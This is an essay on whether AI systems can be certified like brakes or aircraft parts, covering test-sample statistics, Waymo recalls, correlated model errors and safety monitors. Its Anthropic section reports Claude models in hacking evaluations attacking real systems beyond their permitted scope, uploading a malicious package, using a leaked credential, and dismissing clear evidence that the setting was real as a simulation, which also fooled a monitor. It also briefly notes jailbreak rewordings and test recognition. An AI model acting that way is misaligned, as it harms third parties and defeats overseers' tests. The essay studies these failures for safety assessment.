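The greatest difficulty is the margin in the last step. They calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule about how far a sample average can stray from the true average. For a margin of t, it requires

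n ≥ ln(1/a) ÷ 2t².

The upper bound must be below 10⁻⁹, so the margin must be too, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. At 99 percent confidence, a margin that small requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. A computer that checked a million pictures a second would need about 73,000 years. The failure-free formula requires 4.6 × 10⁹ pictures, which the same computer could check in 77 minutes if the pictures were available. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but their paper doesn't include the result.

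Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples because the number grows with the inverse square of the margin, and because the inequality doesn't account for the low variation that rare failures produce. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative. A statistical method suited to rare events could cut the number by a factor of hundreds of millions, so this problem does not rule out their idea.

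The units also don't match, because the limit is per hour and the test estimates a failure probability per picture. At ten pictures a second, the permitted failure probability per picture would be 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a failure-free test would need about 170 trillion pictures.

A developer can estimate the rate of very rare errors from a modest sample by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, but in a sample of 1,000 scores, only one or two would normally lie more than three standard deviations above it. The developer can therefore check the middle of the curve, but has to assume that its far end has the same shape. Butler and Finelli had warned against this kind of extrapolation.

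Levy and Perl cite checks in which the method's estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answer on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and within 0.17 percent in a test with misspelled text. But an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the limit in the braking example. The misspellings also produced scores that often failed the check for a bell curve, and the method can't support a formal certificate when that happens.

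A more basic weakness is that the test uses only pictures the model already classifies correctly, so it measures only whether glare or scratches change a right answer into a wrong one. A model that missed a third of pedestrians in perfect conditions could pass if glare and scratches rarely stopped it from recognising the others. An authority would have to test for ordinary mistakes separately.

The sampling becomes practical when the limit is less ambitious. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes at least 2.3 million pictures under Hoeffding's inequality and about 4,600 under the failure-free formula.

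### What the numbers take for granted

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Consecutive video frames aren't, because they show nearly the same scene. If each pedestrian stays in view for ten seconds, 4.6 billion frames at ten a second contain only about 46 million separate encounters. Altered copies of one picture have the same limitation. Testing a million versions of one street scene can show in detail how the system handles glare on that street, but provides very little evidence about other streets.

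The trials must also resemble real use. The Therac machines failed more or less often depending on who used them, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Herd and colleagues' detector found 65 percent of people on clear days, 58 percent on rainy nights and 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall figure was also 65 percent, because foggy pictures were too rare to affect it much. The same detector could perform much worse than its average on a foggy coast.

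With only 22 people in the fog sample, the true detection rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 45 percent. A regulator who cares about fog needs a separate, larger sample for it, and another for each combination of conditions that might matter, so testing for the worst case takes many more tests than measuring average accuracy. Frueh quotes Thomas Dietterich, a member of the National Academies committee, as saying that machine-learning researchers generally look at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

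Text has no obvious equivalent of weather, so it is harder to decide what a representative sample would be. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the formatting of harmful requests made leading chatbots switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. Two testers who asked for the same things in slightly different ways could therefore measure different failure rates. Conditions can also change after the test, so even a well-chosen sample can go out of date.

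Finally, the model must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every significant update. A developer who releases a new version every few months could never finish a test that takes years.

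A large fleet could shorten the wait. Herd and colleagues describe "shadow mode", in which a model runs in a vehicle and records its decisions without controlling anything. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would log 400 million hours. Nine months without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the model failed less than once in 100 million hours. Showing a rate below one in a billion hours would take seven and a half years without a failure. Butler and Finelli did not expect testers to have more than about ten copies of a system, so a carmaker today could collect test hours much faster than they assumed. But the carmaker would have to leave the model unchanged throughout the test and have some automatic way of recognising its mistakes.

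### What earlier evidence can add

Regulators rarely know nothing about a product before testing it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they already believe with the test results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, two numbers, a and b, describe the earlier belief. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is

((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

If a is 1, b works like extra hours of failure-free testing. Suppose a regulator wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, and the developer has tested it for 1,000 hours without one. The earlier evidence must then be equal to 999,000 hours of failure-free testing. The test contributes only a thousandth of the total, so the regulator would have reached nearly the same conclusion without it.

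Experience with similar products could in principle count for that much, but it adds up slowly. If a development method has produced n successful products and no failures, and the regulator had no prior opinion of it, the probability that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is 1 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. AI developers face the same problem when they want to use experience with an old model as evidence about its replacement.

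Bayesian methods are more helpful in showing where evidence is limited. Herd and colleagues calculated their detector's reliability starting from both a pessimistic and an optimistic belief. For clear days, with 4,242 observations, the two estimates were almost identical, at 64.99 and 65.03 percent. For fog at dawn or dusk, they were 22 and 28 percent. A regulator who saw this gap would know that the fog estimates still depended partly on the starting belief, and could ask for more tests in fog or forbid the car to drive in those conditions.

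Another option is to require less reliability from the software. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A developer can show with 99 percent confidence that software fails no more often than that by running about 46,000 realistic tests without a failure. If a plant needs a lower risk, its designers have to add protection that doesn't depend on the same software.

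## How do AI errors differ from the failures of engineered parts?

The limits on testing apply to any product that rarely fails, including valves. Trained models also have problems that parts such as valves and brakes mostly lack. Some are worse versions of familiar software problems, and a few have no equivalent in those parts.

### Conditions the model has not met

A brake pad grips less well when it is hot or wet. Engineers know this in advance because friction depends on a short list of factors, such as temperature, pressure and water, and they can test the extremes of each. A trained model works best on inputs that resemble its training examples, but nobody has a similar list of the ways a new input might differ from them. When the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained or tested on, engineers call the difference distribution shift. The model usually produces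 an answer anyway, with no sign that the input was unfamiliar.

Roadworks can change a road overnight. In April 2026, Waymo taxis near Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, and in May seven more drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the recall report quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone looks like distribution shift, but wrong priorities could be an ordinary design mistake, so distribution shift may explain only some of the thirteen incidents. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* lists earlier problems with flooded roads and school buses.

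Regulators' traditional remedy is to restrict a product to the conditions in which it works. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere else but kept its taxis running on other roads. Distribution shift therefore limits what a certificate can cover, but doesn't make certification pointless. The remedy depends on somebody noticing which conditions cause trouble, and in this case that happened only after the cars had entered construction zones.

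### New versions

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by updating its software to detect and avoid freeway construction zones. It began updating 3,871 vehicles on 16 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The update clearly didn't eliminate the mistake, but we can't tell whether it made the mistake rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove.

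Retraining an AI model can change weights throughout it, so a version that recognises traffic cones better may recognise something else worse, whereas replacing a car's brake pipe doesn't change its steering. The developer therefore has to repeat old tests as well as run new ones, which makes certification slower and more expensive for AI than for a part that stays the same for ten years. But a company can send a correction to every car without waiting for owners to visit a garage. Regulators can deal with frequent updates by requiring new tests, provided developers accept fewer releases.

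### Wrong answers that look right

A leaking brake circuit lowers the fluid level, which turns on a warning lamp. A false statement from a chatbot leaves no such physical trace, so developers often ask a second model to check the first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied how often this check fails because both models accept the same false claim. The study tested 15 models on pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72".

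If a model accepts both a true arithmetic statement and a false one that contradicts it, a simple program can detect the contradiction without knowing any arithmetic. The program can't detect the error if the model accepts only the false statement, because that answer is consistent and has the same form as a correct one. Suppose two models accept the false statement in the same 10 pairs out of 100, and both also accept the true one in 6 of those pairs. The program will catch the 6 contradictions and miss the other 4 errors. A model trained to be consistent will mostly make errors that the program misses.

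In the worst results, 37 percent of the claims that two models agreed on were false. Half of the test statements were false by design, so the figure would be lower for ordinary text. The researchers also trained a detector to find shared errors from the models' internal signals. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of data. Distribution shift affected the detector too, reducing this to about 65 percent on new kinds of data, where guessing would achieve 50 percent.

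Aircraft have hidden failures too, and mechanics find them through regular inspections. An inspector can find AI errors the same way when the right answer is available later, as when a biopsy confirms or refutes an AI's reading of a scan. AI errors are much less like brake failures when nobody ever learns the right answer, or when the user acts on the wrong answer before the right one is known.

### One mistake in every copy

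In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because they had trouble with flooded roads. NHTSA's recall report estimates that 100% of them have the defect. When a carmaker recalls cars because of a bad batch of parts, it often expects to find the defect in only a small share of them. But every copy of a program has the same mistakes, whether the program is a calendar app or a trained model.

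Shared mistakes change the pattern of harm even if the average stays the same. Suppose a million people each use an AI system once a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful error. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 people are harmed every day. If they all have the same cause, 999 days may pass with nobody harmed, and then a million people are harmed on the next. Regulators treat these patterns differently, which is why the British limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people exists.

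Using several different models would help if they made different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give the probability that two models accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same one 1 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for the models' written answers, the figure rises to 3.25 percent. In one set of measurements, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims.

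Other researchers have found that models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong agreed on the wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model was right.

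Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of the models failed the same 17. That is about two and a half times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The number is small, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

AI models seem to share errors more than people do, although people also share misconceptions and many will choose the same tempting wrong option. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A second AI model is therefore a worse backup than a second brake circuit. Engineers already know how to treat common-cause failures, so AI errors can still be compared with the failures of engineered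 parts, but the requirements are harder to meet with AI.

### Inputs chosen to cause a failure

A failure rate is an average over the inputs a system receives, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If each rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, an attacker who tried 59 versions would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could then publish the successful wording for others to use.

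A vandal can cut a car's brake pipe, but the second brake circuit will still stop the car, and the vandal has to reach each car separately. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from the world. In her view, an attack can be one hazard among others, so engineers should include security analysis in a wider safety assessment. Security analysis alone would miss the harm a system causes when nobody is attacking it.

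Of these differences, deliberate manipulation most undermines the case for certifying AI by its failure rate, because no random sample can represent an opponent who studies the product and adapts. Regulators would need a different kind of evidence, such as the results of attacks by independent experts and proof that a manipulated system could do only limited harm.

### Tests that the model can recognise

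A brake can't detect that it is being tested, but some AI models write in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test, which makes their good behaviour during the test less reassuring. This problem can arise in AI models without anyone intending it, whereas engineered products have had it when somebody built it in, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests.

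In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company had been testing Claude models on hacking exercises and had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real.

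Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three of the cases. The company first considered them closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When its researchers edited the record to make the real setting more obvious, Mythos 5 generally continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the exercise allowed the attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. A third stopped when it realised the setting was real, though it usually continued when the researchers reran the episode.

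Anthropic's tests before release had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. The models might behave better in the real world, or they might again mistake it for a simulation.

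Running the same test a million more times wouldn't solve this problem. A regulator would need some evidence from real use, or tests that the model could not distinguish from real use.

### No stated conditions of use

Khlaaf's other main argument is that the risks of general-purpose AI models are impossible to evaluate because the models usually have no stated operating domain, meaning the conditions in which a product is meant to work. The FAA certifies a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and it has no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Developers of driverless cars state an operating domain, since a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow.

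Anthropic's incidents show how much a failure rate depends on the conditions it covers. The company searched its records twice and then ran the simulation, which gives three possible rates for harmful runs:

| What is counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All records in the wider search | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Hacking exercises with possible internet access, first search | 6 of 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
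| Simulation of the Mythos 5 incident | About 80% | 4 in 5 |

None of these rates is the failure rate of "Claude". The first includes millions of records in which the model had no opportunity to do this kind of harm, and the last covers a situation designed to provoke it. The rates also combine different models. Advocates and critics of AI could each quote a real rate that supports their case.

Khlaaf proposes that developers describe the operating domain by listing the application, the people involved, the ways something could go wrong, the groups that might suffer discrimination, and the assets at risk. They would then assess each intended use separately. This would work for a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes. It is less suitable for a public chatbot, because a developer could list three modest uses and disclaim responsibility for the thousands of others that everyone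 expects. Her argument is therefore strong against certifying a general-purpose model once for all uses, but weak against certifying a product built from it for a stated purpose.

### Whether testing needs a causal theory

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make a more general case against certifying AI like cars or drugs. They argue that a crash test is informative because physics connects it to other crashes, so a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should also withstand one at 30. Researchers running drug trials also rely on theory, using pharmacology to identify which traits matter, such as body weight, and therefore which patients to include. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models, lets a model use any pattern that produces right answers during training. Nobody knows which patterns the model has learned, so a regulator cannot infer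 from the tested inputs how it will handle others.

The researchers give the example of a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. The regulator tests it with three dangerous requests, such as "Can you help me build a bomb?", and three harmless ones, including a question about building a tent. By accident, all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the harmless ones does. A toy that refused every request containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it could still explain how to build a bomb to a child who asked without using that word. Adding a harmless request for help would expose this rule, but a bigger test might contain another accidental pattern that nobody had noticed. They conclude that nobody can currently know whether any benchmark, however large, indicates future behaviour.

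Medicine provides good evidence that this conclusion is too strong. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970 and metformin for diabetes in 1994 because patients improved in trials, and scientists still disagree about how both drugs work. The trials were useful because the patients in them resembled later patients. The toy could be tested the same way. If testers drew 3,000 requests at random from those children really make, and the toy handled all of them properly, it would probably fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind, whatever rule it followed. A toy that followed the "help" rule would soon fail this test, because children often ask for help with harmless things.

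Stanovsky and colleagues concede that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain, but argue that scientists can revise their theory when a drug causes harm, whereas deep learning has no theory to revise. They also warn that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark will end up fitting it to accidental features of the benchmark. That is a good reason to use new questions for every official test, but not to give up testing.

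Only the argument's point about extrapolation holds up. A random sample supports conclusions about similar cases, but extending them to other cases requires some theory of what makes cases alike. The researchers cite thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Evidence that it was safe for adults was a poor guide to its effects on the unborn. Even crash tests extrapolate less well than the argument suggests. In 2012, an American insurers' institute began testing frontal crashes that hit only the outer edge of a car, and most of the first luxury models it tested did badly, despite good results in its older frontal test.

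The human body also changes slowly, while a chatbot and the requests people send it can both change within months. The argument is therefore convincing for a toy that will talk about anything, but much less so for a camera system that inspects one type of weld in one factory, where testers can keep drawing new samples.

### An old problem in engineering

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is a special case. Engineers have long dealt with behaviour that seemed inexplicable. On one Space Shuttle mission, for example, a crack made one electronic component behave like another, and the control units read the same sensors differently. Kroll and colleagues argue that developers who believed machine learning was entirely new have widely abandoned requirements engineering, the practice of working out what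 a system must do before building it.

One healthcare model was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest medical needs. Its developers used past spending as a measure of need, but Black patients had spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. A reviewer could have prevented this without understanding neural networks, by asking whether spending was a good measure of illness.

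Kroll and colleagues' main counterexample to the claim that software is different is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and postpone new features if a service exceeds it. Khlaaf, however, says AI developers can't simply copy this discipline, because they can't quantify a model's new kinds of failure in the same way. She is more persuasive about measurement, since a computer can automatically detect that a website is down but not that a chatbot's legal advice is wrong. Kroll and colleagues are more persuasive about organisations, since a company can write down requirements, investigate near misses and give its safety staff the power to delay a release without knowing a precise failure rate.

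Anthropic's incidents involved both ordinary engineering failures and new problems. The exercises had no written limits on which systems the models could attack, and a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. These failures have known remedies, and the company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four cases. But engineers could not have predicted the other problems from any established checklist. A model explained away evidence that the setting was real, and when Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the model's reasoning, the monitor also concluded that the setting was simulated.

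### Part or operator

An AI agent that drives a taxi or handles office tasks does a person's job, so it may seem natural to license it like a person. Regulators judge a part against a specification, but they license drivers and pilots through exams and supervised practice. In the United States, a private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flying, including 20 with an instructor, and an airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours.

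These numbers are tiny by the standards of reliability testing. Even 1,500 hours without a serious mistake would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the pilot averages less than one serious mistake per 500 hours. Examiners accept this because they already know a lot about people. They can assume that a candidate who stops at a red light will also stop when a police officer raises a hand.

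That assumption is unsafe for AI. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But one of the November recalls that Rivers describes covered all 4,488 vehicles because they could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. A system can be much better than people at most of a job and worse at something any learner can do, so a short test designed for people is weak evidence of a machine's overall ability.

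Supervised practice, by contrast, is more informative for AI than for people. If 4,488 cars run the same software, an hour on the road produces 4,488 hours of experience with it, more than a typical driver gets in ten years. The evidence applies to every copy until the software changes. Proposals to license medical AI provisionally rely on a similar idea.

Whether an AI is treated as a part or an operator also affects who is responsible. If it is a part, the company that builds it into a product has to show that the whole product is safe when the AI fails. If it is an operator, a regulator can limit what it may do and withdraw its licence. But Stanovsky and colleagues point out that punishment cannot reform an AI system as it might a careless driver, so somebody else has to face the threat of a penalty.

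Blame for an AI error may fall on the wrong person. When an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the woman. Kroll and colleagues argue that people make poor backups for automation because they lose track of what is happening when they aren't in control. This problem also affects Stanovsky and colleagues' proposal to require human oversight of every high-risk decision an AI system makes.

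California's treatment of Waymo combines the two approaches. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how the DMV added a freeway restriction to the permit that covers the company's whole fleet. Suspending a reckless driver's licence affects only that driver, but this restriction applied to every Waymo car in the state, which was reasonable because the cars shared the same fault. The DMV could do this because it knew which company was responsible, where the cars were allowed to drive and what they had done wrong. A regulator would have to establish all three before it could restrict an agent that fills in forms across the web in the same way.

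## Can a safe vehicle or aircraft be built around an AI component that makes mistakes?

Two unreliable brake circuits can make a reliable brake, and engineers would like to do the same with AI by adding a device that catches its errors. But simple devices often can't detect what the AI has missed, and devices that can detect it usually contain AI too.

### A detector and an independent check

Suppose a driverless shuttle has a camera whose AI misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Its designers add a laser scanner with conventional software that brakes for any large object it detects ahead. The scanner misses 1 pedestrian in 100. Either device can stop the shuttle, so it hits someone only if both fail. If their errors were independent, both would fail once in 100,000 encounters.

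But fog hides people from the camera and also scatters the laser beam. Suppose 1 encounter in 100 happens in fog:

| | Share of encounters | AI misses | Scanner misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Fog | 1% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 40 |
| All encounters | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4,000 |

Each device still has the same average error rate, but the shuttle hits people 25 times as often as the multiplication predicted, almost always in fog. This is the same problem as the wrong fluid in two brake circuits, except that neither device has broken. Testers who measured each device separately would get both averages right but would not discover that the devices tend to fail together.

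Halving the AI's error rate would only reduce the shuttle's collisions to 1 pedestrian in 8,000. Keeping it in its depot on foggy days would reduce them to 1 in 400,000, which is why restricting the operating domain is a common remedy. But this depends on detecting the fog. If a detector identifies fog in nine foggy encounters out of ten, the shuttle hits about 1 pedestrian in 36,000, and most of the remaining risk comes from fog the detector misses.

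The National Academies committee warns that this arrangement may itself depend on a trained model that will sometimes be wrong. A car can use satellite positioning to check that it is on a permitted road, but it may need a camera and a trained model to judge the light or the weather. Recognising unfamiliar objects is harder still, because a neural network learns only the features that its training task requires. A network trained to tell cars from lorries might use only height. It would then classify a horse-drawn carriage of car height as an ordinary car, with nothing inside the network to mark the carriage as unfamiliar. Developers try to prevent this by training on more varied data, but the committee sees no guarantee that the data will include every kind of variation that matters.

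Designers can also make the machine act cautiously when the model is uncertain. In the committee's example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may allow the camera to recognise it. This only helps if the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors, because this safeguard won't slow the car if the model confidently misses a pedestrian.

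Extra checks can also add false alarms. If the shuttle's camera triggers the brakes for no reason once in 10,000 miles and its scanner does so once in 1,000, the shuttle will brake needlessly about eleven times in 10,000 miles, and someone may run into the back of it. Making the shuttle brake only when both devices agree would remove nearly all the false alarms, but it would then hit about 1 pedestrian in 93, because it would not brake if either device missed the pedestrian.

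### Stopping and handing over

A monitor that overrides the AI needs something safe to do next. A train can stop, and a car usually can, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. Even in a car, the standard response can be wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that any set of test cases would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels.

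Handing control to a person works best when the system can predict when it will reach its limits, as at the end of a permitted stretch of motorway. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. Ten seconds is far too long to wait for a driver to correct a mistake in perception. In the 2018 Uber crash, the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her.

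The person also has to know that something is wrong. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerts and a workable way to override the system and recover.

### How far to trust the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying on the AI component as little as possible. They describe a "trustworthiness perspective", in which developers try to make the model itself reliable through careful training and testing, and then count on it in their safety argument. They prefer a "dependability perspective", in which developers rely on the model little or not at all and surround it with simpler components that engineers fully understand. They argue that testing alone can't justify very high confidence in a model, and that nobody understands the inside of a trained model well enough to supply the rest.

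This works very well when the guard needs no AI. Suppose a neural network flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation program can check the drone's position and turn it back at the boundary. The safety argument then depends on the navigation program, and the network could fly erratically without endangering anyone outside. Designers can sometimes change a product to make this possible, such as by running a driverless bus on its own fenced track so that it doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

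In city traffic, the guard needs accurate data on where everyone is. A conventional program can check whether a planned turn would hit anything on the car's internal map of its surroundings. But if the AI has left a pedestrian off the map, the check will pass even if the turn would hit them.

Adding sensors did not solve this problem for Uber. The test car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner (lidar). According to Bloomfield and Rushby, radar classified the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, as a vehicle. Lidar then classified her as "other", as a vehicle, alternately as each, as a bicycle, as unknown and finally as a bicycle again. Because the label kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. The sensors had detected her in some form for several seconds, and the fault lay in how the car combined their results. Later cars use better methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby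 say nobody yet knows how to give strong assurance for them.

One possible guard is a simple emergency brake with its own sensors, but it can't prevent every kind of crash. An American government study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, only some of which are collisions with something ahead. In tests by the American Automobile Association, the emergency brakes in current cars did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. The counter-argument is that a car about to crash can do little except brake or swerve, so a guard doesn't need to understand how the danger arose. Bloomfield and Rushby take this argument seriously, provided somebody can show that the guard always picks the right response.

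One proposed design copies nuclear power stations, which have a control system for normal running, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system that engineers can vouch for. In a car, the main AI would drive, a more cautious AI would monitor for danger, and a conventional emergency brake would be the last resort. Suppose the main AI classifies an object in the road as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Neither the cautious AI nor the emergency brake can identify the object. The brake would stop the car violently, but the cautious AI can change lanes early enough to avoid both the object and the violent stop. The safety claim depends on the brake, so the AI layers only have to make emergency stops rare.

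This is convincing for the drone and the fenced bus. For a taxi in a city, it is good practice but does not prove safety, because no conventional last resort yet handles every hazard there. A second AI system of a different design would usually help, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to prove that the two would fail independently.

### From an aircraft's safety target to a single image

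If engineers do rely on the model, they need to know how well it must perform. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works this out for an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network detects "No Entry" signs in images from an onboard camera so that the system can warn the crew.

The pilots are still supposed to see the signs themselves, so the safety assessment classes a missing or false warning as minor. Aviation's limit for minor failures is one in 1,000 flight hours. Pai gets from there to the neural network as follows:

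1. A flight lasts four hours on average, so the limit permits 4 failures in 1,000 flights.
2. The assessment also has to cover other causes, such as hardware faults, and leaves missed signs 4 failures in 10,000 flights.
3. An aircraft passes two such signs in an average flight, so the system may miss each sign with a probability of 2 in 10,000.
4. The system examines 12 images in a row and gives a warning if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
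5. If the network misses the sign in a proportion p of images, independently each time, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
6. This equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down for safety and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1.

Even if the network overlooks one sign in ten, the aviation system as a whole would miss only about 5 signs in 100,000. If five detections were enough for a warning, the system could tolerate a network that missed about 17 percent of images, but it would also give more false warnings.

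This calculation is valid only if the images are independent, and they aren't. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop, including three seconds for the pilot to react. The system must detect the sign from 85 metres, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for all 12 images. If dirt or glare made the network miss the sign in all 12 images whenever it missed it in one, a 10 percent miss rate per image would mean that the system missed 10 percent of signs, 500 times the permitted rate.

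Pai acknowledges this and answers that independence is assumed only to set the requirement. Testers must still check the finished system with realistic image sequences, and it must also meet the limit of 2 in 10,000 for whole encounters. This is reasonable, but it makes the 10 percent figure much less informative than it looks, because a network could meet that figure and still fail the limit for whole encounters. Checking that limit directly would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign, by the formula for a failure-free test. Cameras on many aircraft at a few airports could record that many.

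The independence assumption also makes stricter targets look easier to meet than they are. If the permitted failure rate were a hundred times lower, as it is for major failures, the same formula would only require the network to cut its misses from about 12 percent of images to 6 percent. It isn't credible that halving the misses would make an aircraft a hundred times safer. Pai also leaves out images in which the network detects a sign that isn't there, and says this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

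Still, the method connects AI accuracy to aviation targets, despite the complaint that the two are unrelated. It converts a rate per hour into a rate per image, with every assumption stated. It also treats the network's poor performance as an event with a probability, whereas aviation usually keeps software out of failure calculations.

### When engineers can list every error

In one unusual case, engineers can find all of a network's mistakes in advance. New collision-avoidance systems for aircraft look up their advice in a table that gives the best manoeuvre for each combination of distance, direction and speed. The table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but a recent flight computer has only about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

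Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tried a remedy on simplified versions of the system. They ran the network on every entry in the table and, for each one it got wrong, stored the correct answer in a small second table. In flight, the computer would look in the small table first and use the network only if the situation wasn't there. The networks got at least 97 percent of entries right, and the small tables corrected the rest. For horizontal manoeuvres, the network and small table together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

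The result is correct for every entry in the table, so the method needs no statistics. But real aircraft also meet situations between the entries, and the tables for the full systems may be up to 10,000 times larger than those in the experiment. More importantly, the method needs a complete list of right answers, which does not exist for recognising pedestrians.

### What aviation regulators allow

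Aviation authorities are adapting their rules slowly, and have begun with uses in which an AI mistake would do limited harm. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They would set general standards for AI that assists people or works alongside them, including standards for evidence about the training data and for the role of human operators. The industry comment period closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet published its replies when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on the proposal in September.

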